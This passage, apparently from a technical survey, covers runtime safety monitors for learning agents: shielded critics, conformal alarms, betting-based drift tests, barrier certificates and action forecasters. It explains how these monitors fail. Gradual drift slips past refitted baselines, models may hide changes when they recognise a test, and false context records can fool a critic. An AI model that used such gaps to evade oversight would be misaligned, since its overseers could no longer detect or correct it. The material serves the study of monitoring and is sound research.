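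The critic's training also depends on the policy, because the critic learns to estimate future cost assuming that the unshielded policy will choose the next action. In continuous control, where there are infinitely many possible actions, the shield checks only eight candidates drawn from the guarded policy. If a robot's context led it to choose dangerous commands 99 per cent of the time, all eight would be dangerous in 0.99⁸, or 92 per cent, of decisions. The shield would then have no safe action to pick, however accurate its critic. Something similar may have happened in HalfCheetah, where no candidate passed the check in about a fifth of decisions with budget remaining, and raising the number of candidates from 1 to 16 made almost no difference. A safety filter avoids this problem by having its own fallback policy.

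The soft shield can also choose an action that it has marked as over budget. This happened in 1.3 to 4.5 per cent of decisions in four environments and in 25.8 per cent in HalfCheetah. These figures would be higher under the theorem's definition, because the deployed shield multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before comparing it with the action's predicted cost. If the agent has 10 left and the factor is 1.25, an action with a predicted cost of 12 passes without penalty. Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem does not certify the safety of the running system.

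### Results on the five benchmarks

The researchers compared SCARED with and without the shield on 100 test tasks per environment. After a short period of adaptation, the shielded agent had a higher return in four of the five environments and an equal or lower average cost in all five. In the dark room, its return was 0.90 instead of 0.62, and its cost 0.87 instead of 1.66. In Point and Car, the shielded agent at first paid more than the unshielded one and became cheaper only from the third and second episode respectively. The original problem limits the cost of every episode, so a method can do well on the average and still fail where the context is short. (The paper on the shield requires only the average over all episodes to stay within budget.)

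They also repeated the comparison across a range of budgets:

| Environment | Change in total return with the shield | Change in average cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% |

The shielded agent's average cost stayed within most of the budgets. It went over mainly when the budget was close to zero, because even a small error in the critic could then cause a violation. This limits the method's use for failures that must never happen, for which engineers would set the budget to zero. The tasks are partly responsible, since an agent that discovers obstacles only by touching them can't explore without risking some cost, whatever its critic predicts.

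Kwon and colleagues suggest that the shield was so cautious in HalfCheetah because the forecasts of the next encoding were least accurate there. This explanation is uncertain, because in their measurements the forecast errors changed the critic's predictions less in HalfCheetah than in any other environment. That comparison is rough, since each environment has its own cost scale.

Another test in the dark room separated the effect of the check from that of the better encoder. With the encoder alone, the agent's average cost was 2.00, higher than SCARED's 1.66. Adding the check lowered it to 0.92, so the reduction in cost depended on the check, at least in this task.

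### Contexts that training did not include

In an unfamiliar kind of context, the shield can still calculate the remaining budget, because this only requires subtracting the costs observed so far. The theorem's inequality also still holds if ε and L are large enough to cover the new situation, but the bound may then be too loose to be useful. The critic's predictions are not guaranteed to stay accurate, because they depend on how well the encoder generalises.

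The clearest evidence comes from runs longer than the training sequences. One shielded agent was trained on sequences of 300 steps, or about ten episodes in the dark room, and its context was then allowed to grow to 1,500 steps. Its average cost rose from 1.15 in the tenth episode to 4.66 in the fiftieth. Over the same episodes, the average cost of an agent trained on sequences of 1,500 steps fell from 2.38 to 0.62. The agent trained on shorter sequences did better at first but got worse once its context was longer than any in its training.

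Limiting the length of the context did not solve the problem. The agents for Point and Car had trained on sequences of about twenty episodes, and the researchers ran them for a hundred. The context kept only the latest 1,500 steps, the same length as in training. In Point, the average cost rose from 1.7 in the twentieth episode to 11.5 in the hundredth, which is still within many of the budgets used in the main tests (10 to 50). In Car, the return fell from 0.91 in the twentieth episode to 0.04 in the fiftieth. The latest episodes of a long run may differ in content from anything in training, for instance because the early exploration has dropped out of the record, but the paper does not test this explanation.

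These runs measure the policy and the shield together, so they don't show whether the critic's predictions became wrong or the policy stopped offering good candidates while the critic remained accurate. Comparing predicted with actual costs during a run, or putting a different policy behind the same frozen shield, could distinguish the two, but the paper reports neither test. The tests with new layouts don't distinguish them either, because each agent gathered its own record by acting in the task, as it had in training. None of the experiments inserted another agent's history, removed selected memories or gave the agent a sudden reason to behave differently.

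Reading the context also creates a weakness, because the policy and the critic share an encoder and learn about hazards from the same record. A false record of probes with no safety cost could make the robot more likely to probe and also lower the critic's estimate of a probe's safety cost. It would not change the estimate of a critic that reads only the state.

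## Behavioural baselines and anomaly alarms

A behavioural baseline is a record of an agent's normal conduct, used to raise an alarm when the agent does something unusual. Unlike rules, specifications and safety critics, it doesn't require a description of failure, so engineers can use it where nobody can list the dangers in advance. But because the baseline describes the monitored agent's own behaviour, any change in that behaviour directly affects its accuracy.

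### From a record to an alarm

Engineers build such an alarm in four steps:

1. They choose features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour, such as the length of an agent's emails or the speed of a robot's arm.
2. They record these features over a period they accept as normal and estimate their distribution.
3. They choose a false-alarm rate, such as 1 per cent, and set a threshold that normal behaviour crosses that often.
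4. The monitor compares each new observation with the threshold and raises an alarm if the observation crosses it.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold without assuming a particular distribution shape. As Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *WATCH*, each observation gets a score for how unusual it is, such as its distance from the average. The p-value of a new observation is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If the new score is higher than all 99 recorded scores, its p-value is 1/100, and a monitor with a 1 per cent threshold raises an alarm.

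Like the margins for pedestrians, this method requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the observations is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/100. This holds whether the behaviour is good or bad, but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate is policy-dependent, because the policy partly determines whether the observations are exchangeable.

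### Why learning from outcomes breaks the calibration

Suppose an agent starts with tool A, which fails half the time, and switches permanently to tool B after the first failure. Its first two choices are A then B with probability 1/2 and never B then A, but exchangeability requires the two orders to be equally likely. The tools and the agent's weights stay the same, so the calibration fails only because the second choice depends on the outcome of the first.

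*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes feedback covariate shift for policies that engineers update in rounds. Each policy depends on past observations and determines which data come next. An in-context learner can change its policy after any step, so engineers may not get even one full round of data from the same policy for calibration.

### A worked example with one feature

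Suppose an office agent writes emails, and the monitored feature is their length, rescaled so that the baseline distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A two-sided alarm with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on the baseline flags every value below −2.58 or above 2.58.

The agent then learns from its context that customers prefer detailed answers, and its average email becomes two standard deviations longer. The upper threshold is now only 0.58 standard deviations above the new mean, so each new email has a 0.28 probability of crossing it. If the agent writes 1,000 emails a day, daily alarms rise from about 10 to about 280, although nothing harmful has happened.

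Suppose instead that the agent starts emailing confidential files to outsiders. If the lengths of these messages have the same distribution as those of its harmless ones, the alarm flags the same share of them, 1 per cent.

Faced with 280 alarms a day, the engineers will probably refit the baseline to the recent emails.

| Behaviour | Baseline | Share of emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 1% |
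| longer emails, harmless | original | 28% |
| leaks in emails of the usual length | original | 1% |
| longer emails, harmless or harmful | refitted to them | 1% |
| return to the original length | refitted to longer emails | 28% |

Refitting the baseline restores the false-alarm rate by treating the new behaviour as normal, whether or not it is safe. The refitted baseline would be the same if the emails had become longer because the agent was pasting confidential text into them.

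Frequent automatic refitting can hide a large, gradual change. If the mean rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day and the monitor refits every night, it flags about 1.04 per cent of emails each day, which is hard to distinguish from 1 per cent. After 100 days the mean has moved by ten standard deviations. Comparing the latest emails with the original baseline would expose the change, so it is worth keeping that baseline after a refit.

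### Testing for change at any time

An alarm with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate goes off about once in every hundred normal observations, so a single alarm is weak evidence of change. Repeating an ordinary statistical test as data arrive also makes a false alarm more likely, because each test can produce one. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), a standard confidence bound kept its 10 per cent error rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked continuously.

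Repeated testing also causes false alarms when engineers monitor language models. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares change detectors for systems in which one model grades another's output. A test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged streams in one data set and 67 per cent in another. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on 3 per cent and detected 83 to 100 per cent of real changes.

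Such tests are called anytime-valid. One way to build them is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each conformal p-value arrives, the bettor chooses ε from −1, 0 and 1, and the p-value then multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε · (p − 0.5).

If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this factor averages 1 and no betting strategy can expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is then at most 1/c. A monitor that raises an alarm at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. No factor exceeds 1.5, so the wealth needs at least 12 observations to reach 100, and a single disastrous act cannot set off the alarm on its own.

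An alarm from this test is evidence that behaviour has changed, with a known limit on the error. It is not evidence that the new behaviour is dangerous, because the calculation does not include harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two gradual changes in the data given to a classifier. One barely affected its accuracy, and the other substantially increased its errors. The wealth behaved similarly in both cases, even though the scores depended on the classifier's performance.

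In another test, the monitor was started after a harmful change had happened. The wealth did not grow, because the changed data were exchangeable with each other. An alarm installed after an agent has learned a dangerous habit would have the same problem. Even when the wealth grows after a change, it can fall again as the new data dominate the record, so the monitor can begin to treat the new behaviour as normal without anybody refitting it.

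Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend testing for harm directly. Their monitor calculates an upper confidence limit on the system's original error rate and a lower limit on its current one. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. This test ignores harmless changes, but someone has to determine the true outcome of at least some cases. Their proof also assumes independent observations, and an agent that learns from its outcomes violates that assumption.

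Prinster and colleagues try to design a monitor that separates mild changes from serious ones, using the example of a system that predicts sepsis. If the hospital starts to see somewhat younger patients, the monitor reweights its old data and continues. It raises an alarm if a new microbe changes how age relates to sepsis, or if the new patients are too unlike the old ones for reweighting to work. Earlier versions of the theory left out a necessary assumption, which the researchers have since added.

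### Testing a safety certificate while the robot runs

A betting test can provide more information about danger if it monitors a quantity connected to danger. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such a test in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* to monitor a barrier B. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most B's starting value.

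The average covers the actions the robot takes, so this certificate depends on the guarded policy. A control barrier function only requires a safe action to be available, because the filter can impose it. With this certificate, nothing imposes the safe action, so a change in the robot's behaviour can make the certificate invalid.

The monitor therefore tests whether the barrier still fits what the robot is doing. After each step it multiplies its wealth by

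1 + λ · (B(new state) − B(old state)),

where λ depends only on earlier observations and is small enough to keep the wealth from going negative. If the barrier does not rise on average, neither does the wealth. An alarm at 1/α then has a false-alarm probability of at most α per episode.

Cao and colleagues hold the policy and the barrier fixed within each episode and reset the wealth between episodes. But their proof only requires that the barrier does not rise on average, given the states so far, and it does not need exchangeability. The same bound should therefore hold for an agent that changes within the episode, in which case an alarm would be evidence that the barrier does not fit its current behaviour. (If the robot runs many episodes, engineers have to divide α among them to limit the chance of any false alarm.)

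A certificate can be invalid even when no accident is coming. In one simulated system, a disturbance made the barrier invalid and 47 per cent of a million runs raised an alarm, but none of them left the safe region. A robot can also approach danger without raising an alarm, as long as the barrier's value changes in ways that its conditions allow.

The researchers also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand in 180 runs, and the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of them. When each alarm stopped the arm, that number fell to 19 (11 per cent). The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. The researchers used a lower threshold early in each run, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27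 per cent. With the usual constant threshold, the arm still left the workspace in 22 per cent of the faulty runs. In some runs it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

This monitor could not give any warning at the ledge. The early robot always moves from Back to Edge and then returns, so a barrier that never rises on average must have the same value in both states, and the monitor could first observe a rise only when the robot fell.

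### Monitors for robot failures

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes another robot monitor, which flags inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress as signs that a task is going wrong. It does not need examples of failure.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations of a robot's network during successful runs and fitted a linear formula that uses them to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with how much should remain at that step, based on the average length of successful runs, and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold. For example, if successful runs last 100 steps on average, 40 per cent of the task should remain at step 60, so an estimate of 70 per cent would put the robot 30 percentage points behind.

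AUROC measures how well a monitor separates failed from successful runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The progress monitor reached 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. But an in-context learner may explore first and finish quickly later, so its harmless early episodes would look behind schedule against a baseline from experienced runs.

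The same paper compares other monitors on tasks left out of their training. Two monitors that detect unfamiliar camera images fell from 0.88 to 0.67 and from 0.87 to 0.66, and one that detects unfamiliar activations fell from 0.90 to 0.63. A monitor trained on both successes and failures fell only from 0.93 to 0.90. This suggests that unfamiliarity is a poor substitute for information about failure once the task changes. The evidence about in-context learning is indirect, since the tasks changed but the robot did not learn from its own history.

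*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor keep learning after deployment while the robot's policy stays frozen. After each run, someone reports whether it succeeded. The monitor then refits its last layer to these outcomes, starting from the version it had before deployment. It can therefore learn that a new kind of behaviour leads to failure, whereas a baseline refitted without outcomes would accept the behaviour as normal.

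The monitor adjusts its alarm threshold only after successful runs, because only alarms on those runs are false. With a target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the changes cancel out when one success in ten raises an alarm. After 1,000 successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within about two percentage points of the target, whatever the robot does. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches. When the researchers also adjusted the threshold after failed runs, alarms on those runs raised it, and the monitor flagged only 29 per cent of failed runs instead of 94 per cent.

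In simulations with changes in lighting, objects, cameras and wear, the learning monitor ranked failures better than a frozen copy on four of five test suites, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.05 higher. Its false-alarm rate was 8 to 9 per cent overall, but 19 to 37 per cent when lighting and objects changed together.

The researchers also replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by four different models, in which the task changed without notice. After the change, the learning monitor's AUROC averaged 0.66 and the frozen monitor's 0.54. Both scored 0.53 in the first ten runs after a change, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor scored 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Before any change, the learning monitor did worse than the frozen one, scoring 0.56 against 0.62.

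Each real task had its own fine-tuned network, so these task changes also replaced the policy's weights and don't show how the monitor would handle a frozen network whose context changes. The monitor's labels also record only whether the robot completed the task, so a run that succeeds by dangerous means counts as a success. If an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

### Drift in language-model agents

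A baseline can detect changes that break no rule. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tests this with a scripted stand-in for a language model that chooses among software tools. Over 200 steps, safe tools fall from 75 to 15 per cent of its choices, while tools near the boundary of what the rules permit rise from 20 to 75 per cent. The agent never uses a forbidden tool, so the rule check never triggers, but a measure of deviation from the first 50 steps raises an alarm after about 126 steps of drift. The alarm does not establish that the new mixture is harmful.

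Results with real conversations are much weaker. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. In replayed sessions, the best one detected 6.7 per cent of changes, barely more than chance. In another test with dialogues, most measures detected at most 11 per cent of changes within 33 turns. The dialogues meant to represent stable behaviour also collapsed, and for one measure most detector settings had no threshold that met the 5 per cent target. A growing conversation can therefore spoil the baseline even when nobody introduces a change.

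*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures changes that researchers produced in models by training them further on harmful data. Two samples from an unchanged model gave the same reading within the instrument's stated error. But the harmful training seemed to affect direct answers more than answers after reasoning, so a model could pass with reasoning on and fail with it off. The instrument can also miss a change if the model recognises the test and hides the change. Although these changes came from training, changes within a context are probably also easy to miss, since a test with an empty history may not reveal what an agent does after a long one.

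### Baselines that follow the context

If an agent's behaviour changes with experience, engineers can compare it with other copies at the same stage. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running a system repeatedly on the same task with the same model, tools and initial memory. The baseline then depends on the type of scenario and on what the system has accumulated so far.

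Comparing the deployed agent with copies at the same episode can restore exchangeability between runs, even though episodes within a run are not exchangeable. Suppose engineers run 99 copies for ten episodes and compare the deployed agent's tenth episode with theirs. If all 100 runs start from the same context and face situations drawn in the same way, they are exchangeable, and the deployed agent has a 1 per cent chance of having the strangest tenth episode. This guarantee holds even if every copy has changed its behaviour by then, as long as all the runs use the same frozen map. It no longer applies if somebody adds another robot's records to the deployed agent's context but not to the copies'.

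The number of episodes is also only a rough guide to what an agent has learned. If half of the email agents have switched to longer emails by the tenth episode, a 1 per cent alarm for the mixture has to allow lengths from −2.33 to 4.33. An agent that has not switched could then write an email four standard deviations above its own average without triggering it.

### Reweighting and moving the threshold

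Weighted calibration gives more influence to old observations that resemble the new situation. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, study the case where a policy changes but the environment still responds to each action as before. An old observation of action a in state s then gets the weight

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)],

where d(s) is how often the agent is in state s.

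The researchers tested the method on recorded movements of a real robot arm, using a network that predicts the next camera image. The prediction sets were supposed to contain the true result 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers drew large movements more often than in the calibration data, the unweighted sets contained it only 55 per cent of the time, although the network and the robot were the same. Weighting the calibration observations raised this to 91 per cent, but the 500 observations then carried only as much information as 73 equally weighted ones.

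An abrupt change can cause a larger loss. Suppose the robot at the ledge used to probe on 1 per cent of its visits to Edge and now probes on 80 per cent. Each old probe gets a weight of 80 and each old retreat a weight of about 0.2, so 1,000 old actions provide about as much information as 16 new ones. If the robot never probed before, π_old is zero and no weight can help. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such weights are hard to calculate in practice, particularly when many variables describe the situation.

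Weighting the baseline towards the agent's new policy is useful for monitoring how the environment responds to the agent. But if the monitored feature is the agent's own behaviour, this weighting has the same effect as refitting the baseline, and the monitor classifies the new behaviour as normal.

Adaptive calibration loosens the threshold after too many alarms and tightens it after too few, without needing weights. A symmetric threshold that adapts to the longer emails ends up at about 4.33 in both directions, so the monitor also becomes less sensitive to unusually short ones. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) points out that these methods are designed for external changes. They don't detect the bias that arises when their own output influences which data they receive, for example because an agent avoids actions that have set off alarms.

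### Watching effects instead of actions

A monitor can avoid many false alarms if its features describe the effects of the agent's actions. For example, an alarm triggered by confidential data reaching outside addresses would detect leaks in emails of any length, and would not go off just because the agent started writing longer emails. Its false-alarm rate would stay the same when the agent's behaviour changed, as long as the rate of leaks did not change. However, this approach requires someone to know which effects matter and be able to measure them.

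A monitor that waits for effects also detects a change only after harm has occurred. Suppose a robot is allowed one accident per 1,000 trips, and its new behaviour causes one per 100. A betting test for this change multiplies its wealth by 10 after each accident and by about 0.991 after each trip without one. The wealth reaches 100 after three accidents in 250 trips, but this takes more accidents if they are further apart. Wheel slip can again give an earlier warning if it still precedes accidents under the new behaviour.

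## Monitors that forecast the agent's next actions

A policy-prediction monitor forecasts the agent's next few actions, so it can warn before the agent proposes anything dangerous, whereas a permission check runs only when the agent proposes a call. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Neither turning on the stove nor going to the front porch for a package breaks a rule. A monitor that predicts the robot will stay away too long can send it back before the ten minutes are up.

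### From forecast to alarm

The monitor works in three stages:

1. A predictor estimates the probability of each action the agent might take next.
2. An environment model gives the consequences of those actions. The monitor repeats both stages for as many steps as it needs to look ahead.
3. If the forecast risk exceeds a limit, the monitor alerts a person, stops the agent or sends it a warning.

If π̂(a | s) is the predictor's estimate, the forecast risk of failure within n steps is

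R(s, n) = Σ π̂(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) · R(s′, n − 1),

where the sum runs over actions and next states. R is 1 in a failure state, and R(s, 0) is 0 elsewhere. An on-policy safety critic estimates the same kind of average, but here the predictor is a separate part. Engineers can replace it when the agent's behaviour changes and keep the environment model.

The guarantee still depends on the policy, because a predictor fitted to the robot's early behaviour would underestimate the risk of its later behaviour, as the on-policy critic did.

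### Markov chains fitted to past runs

A Markov chain is a list of states with a fixed probability for each step from one state to another. To build one for an agent, Wang and Wei start from yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. They estimate the probabilities by recording runs and counting the steps between states. In their example, 31 of the 184 steps (16.85 per cent) from the state with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen led to the stove being on. A model-checking program uses the chain to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.

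Such a chain merges the first two stages, because each probability combines the agent's choice with the environment's response. Suppose the log contains 40 visits to Edge, all of which ended at Back. Wang and Wei's usual method adds one to the count of every step that experts consider possible, so the chain's probability of a fall would be 1/42, or 2.4 per cent. The later robot falls on 40 per cent of its visits. Refitting the chain after every visit would hardly help, because that robot lasts only two or three visits on average.

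Wang and Wei call their monitor "policy-agnostic", meaning that it can be attached to any kind of agent, but its guarantee still depends on the agent's policy. Their theorem bounds the difference between the learned chain and the true chain that produced the recorded runs, and an agent whose behaviour changes no longer follows that true chain. They name history-dependent behaviour as a threat to their results. The theorem also needs more data than they collected. In the driving tests, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and they used 30 per scenario.

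The monitor still reduced accidents when the agent behaved much as it had in the recorded runs. Without the monitor, a simulated household agent acted unsafely in 40.6 per cent of tests. Stopping the agent whenever the forecast probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced this to 2.6 per cent, but also reduced task completion from 59.4 to 10.4 per cent. When the monitor sent the agent a written warning instead, the agent acted unsafely in 14.1 per cent of tests and completed the task in 47.7 per cent. But each warning becomes part of the agent's context, so the chain may no longer describe how the agent behaves after reading it.

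In the driving tests, the most lenient threshold raised no alarms on safe runs and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning. The strictest gave as much as 38.66 seconds, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

### Automata learned from agent traces

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds similar models for language-model agents without hand-written conditions. It uses twelve public data sets of recorded runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The program turns each message into a short label, such as "search" or "edit", and builds a finite-state machine whose current state is the last label. The machines have 7 to 43 states. The program forecasts the next label from how often each label followed the current one.

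SWE-agent, one of the systems in the data, fixes software bugs. On 22,288 of its steps, the machine predicted the next label correctly 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 49.1 per cent for always guessing the most common label.

The researchers also used the machines to predict whether a run would fail. A classifier used how often the run visited each state, along with other features such as message lengths and error rates. Given complete runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on its best data set and 0.89 on the only one with safety labels. Labels in the other data sets record whether the agent completed its task, so a failure in those data sets is usually harmless.

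A warning has to come before the run ends, so Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor. It uses two rules, based on how much a run loops and how many different states it has visited. On SWE-agent it raised its alarm after 32 per cent of the run on average and reached an F1 score of 0.904. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of failures that the monitor flags:

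F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

This score looks high mainly because 84.3 per cent of the SWE-agent runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914. The alarm adds little, as measured by its lift, which is precision divided by the overall failure rate.

| Data set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 85.9% | 95.5% | 0.904 | 1.02 |
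| Airline customer service | 76.0% | 79.2% | 0.776 | 1.27 |
| Retail customer service | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.409 | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16.0% | 100% | 0.276 | 1.00 |

A lift of 1.02 means that a flagged run was only 2 per cent more likely to fail than a run picked at random. Out of 1,000 such runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. The monitor would flag about 805 of the failures and 132 of the successes, so stopping every flagged run would end 84 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded. In retail, flagged runs were less likely to fail than the average run. A stricter loop threshold on SWE-agent caused no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures.

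A monitor's F1 score can also change when the agent's behaviour does, even if the monitor keeps the same rules and flags the same shares of failures and successes. If an agent learned within its context to fail on only 20 per cent of runs, and the monitor still flagged 95.5 per cent of failures and 84 per cent of successes, its F1 score would fall from 0.904 to about 0.36.

In the customer-service data, a machine's list of possible steps carried over between language models better than the link between behaviour and failure. A single machine built from the runs of four models could replay the runs of each model, but a failure predictor fitted to one model had an average AUROC of 0.79 on the others, compared with 0.88 on its own. This is only indirect evidence about one agent that changes within its context, because the four models were separate. It does suggest that an agent can adopt a new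 habit made up entirely of familiar steps, which a check for impossible steps would miss.

### Predictors that read the run so far

A machine that uses only the last label makes the same forecast whatever labels came before it. Cho and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on sequences of up to 50 labels. The network predicted the next label correctly 85.0 per cent of the time on the same SWE-agent steps, so the earlier labels contained useful information.

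Some monitors use the run so far without forecasting individual actions. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor trained on the final outcomes of past runs to warn of failure before a new run ends. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a method that learns readable rules for intervening during a run and includes false-alarm control in the learning problem.

A predictor of this kind can adjust to a change within the context if the change appears in its input and resembles changes in its training data. For example, it might learn that a robot that has probed once will probably probe again. But the recurrent network in Cho and colleagues' tests received only labels, not the text of the messages. If a robot received a message containing another robot's records of successful probes, such a network could not adjust its forecasts until the recipient acted on those records.

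### Running a copy of the agent

A copy of the agent with the same weights, context and settings gives the exact distribution of the agent's next action, π(a | s, H). This distribution reflects every change that the current context has already caused, including changes from retrieved memories or another robot's records.

Running a copy of the agent gives little advance warning of the next action alone, because the agent can calculate the same distribution at the same moment. The copy becomes more useful from the second step onwards, but the monitor then has to supply simulated observations and rewards.

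The exact distribution is also hard to calculate for a language-model agent, which may write a long passage of reasoning before it calls a tool. Many different passages can lead to the same call, so the monitor has to run the copy repeatedly and count the results. If the agent takes a dangerous action with probability 0.001, 100 runs will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

*Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains the deployed model to predict its own next tool call. The same network produces both the forecast and the call, but the forecast is learned, so it can still be wrong.

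In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested forecasts of an agent's next five actions in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. One of their agents, MuZero, plans by searching through possible futures. A predictor given only MuZero's current state and action got all five actions right 40 per cent of the time. When it was also given the most explored line of MuZero's plan, it was right 87 per cent of the time.

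For agents without an explicit plan, Chung and colleagues ran the agent's policy in a learned model of the game and gave the result to the predictor. With an accurate game model, this worked even better than giving the predictor a planner's plans. With deliberately poor models, action forecasts based on simulations generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. They suggest that unfamiliar simulated states may make the agent behave differently than it would in the real game.

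The policies in these experiments were fixed after training. An in-context learner is harder to forecast because simulated rewards enter the copy's context. If the simulation wrongly rewards a probe, the copy may learn a habit that the real robot never acquires.

The environment model can also reflect old behaviour. A sample-size result by Goodall and Belardinelli requires enough data on every action that the policy takes with non-negligible probability, but not on the others. After the agent's behaviour changes, the copy may choose one of those other actions, and the model may then predict the wrong consequence.

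The ledge example shows how the three predictors differ. Suppose they all start from records of the early robot and similar robots, including some that learned to probe.

| Change in the robot's context | Chain fitted to the early robot | Predictor that reads recent actions | Copy with the current context |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has survived several recent probes and now probes often | misses it | can follow it | follows it |
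| It has just received another robot's records but has not acted on them | misses it | misses it | follows it |
| It will receive such records on the way to Edge | misses it | misses it | follows it only if the simulation includes the records |

### How errors compound

Small errors at each step make long forecasts unreliable. If a predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right with probability

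0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The figure would be about 20 per cent with the recurrent network's 85.0 per cent accuracy on SWE-agent, and about 1.5 per cent with the state machine's 65.7 per cent.

Errors are rarely independent, so with 95 per cent accuracy at every step, the share of ten-step forecasts without an error can be anywhere between 50 and 95 per cent. It is 50 per cent if no forecast contains more than one error, and 95 per cent if all the errors fall in the same 5 per cent of forecasts. The second pattern gives more error-free forecasts but can be worse for safety, because a predictor fitted to the robot's early behaviour could be right throughout the routine runs and wrong throughout the runs in which the robot has started to probe.

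Accuracy measured one step at a time can also overstate how well a predictor forecasts several steps ahead, because the predictor receives the true history before each step. In a ten-step forecast, it has to build on its own earlier predictions. One wrong action may put the simulated agent in a state the real agent never reaches, and all later predictions then start from that state.

Some errors in predicting an agent's actions don't matter for safety. If a robot can pass a table on either side, predicting the wrong side may not change the forecast risk. A monitor should therefore be tested on how well it predicts both actions and failures. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using recorded runs of language-model agents and looking up to six actions ahead. Safety predictions that were good for the near future were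 often much worse further ahead.

### Rare actions that matter most

Suppose 980 of an agent's 1,000 recorded actions are routine and 20 are exploratory. A predictor that always forecasts the routine action is right 98 per cent of the time and misses every exploratory one. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that, because most steps in their tests were harmless, a model could have fairly high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky ones.

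A predictor that gives probabilities can do better than one that gives only the most likely action. If it gives probing a probability of 2 per cent, the monitor can calculate a 1 per cent risk of falling, even though retreating is still the most likely action. But the predictor needs examples to estimate that probability. If a behaviour occurs in one run out of 100, there is about a 74 per cent chance that a sample of 30 runs contains no example of it. Cho and colleagues' program also removes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of a state.

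The overall frequency of exploration can also be misleading when an agent learns in context. The agent may explore on half its steps after it receives an unfamiliar task and almost never once it has settled into a routine. If the log is mostly routine work, a predictor that relies on the overall frequency will give exploration a low probability just when the agent is about to start exploring. Engineers would need to measure separately how many dangerous actions the predictor catches early and late in the context, since a single accuracy figure for the whole log hides the difference.

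### Whether a warning leads to safer behaviour

A correct forecast prevents an accident only if a person or system acts on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with language models that predicted the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. In one setting, the agent could ask for a prediction and decide how to use it. On a benchmark of digital workflows, agents that asked for a prediction changed their action in 88 to 95 per cent of cases, but the measured rate of safety improvement was 0 to 20 per cent.

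In a stricter setting, an action had to pass the predictive check before the agent could carry it out. On digital workflows, this raised the safety scores of all four models by about 3 to 10 points out of 100, but one model lost 8 points in task completion, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens. On household tasks, the share of confirmed safe successes rose for one model and fell for the other three.

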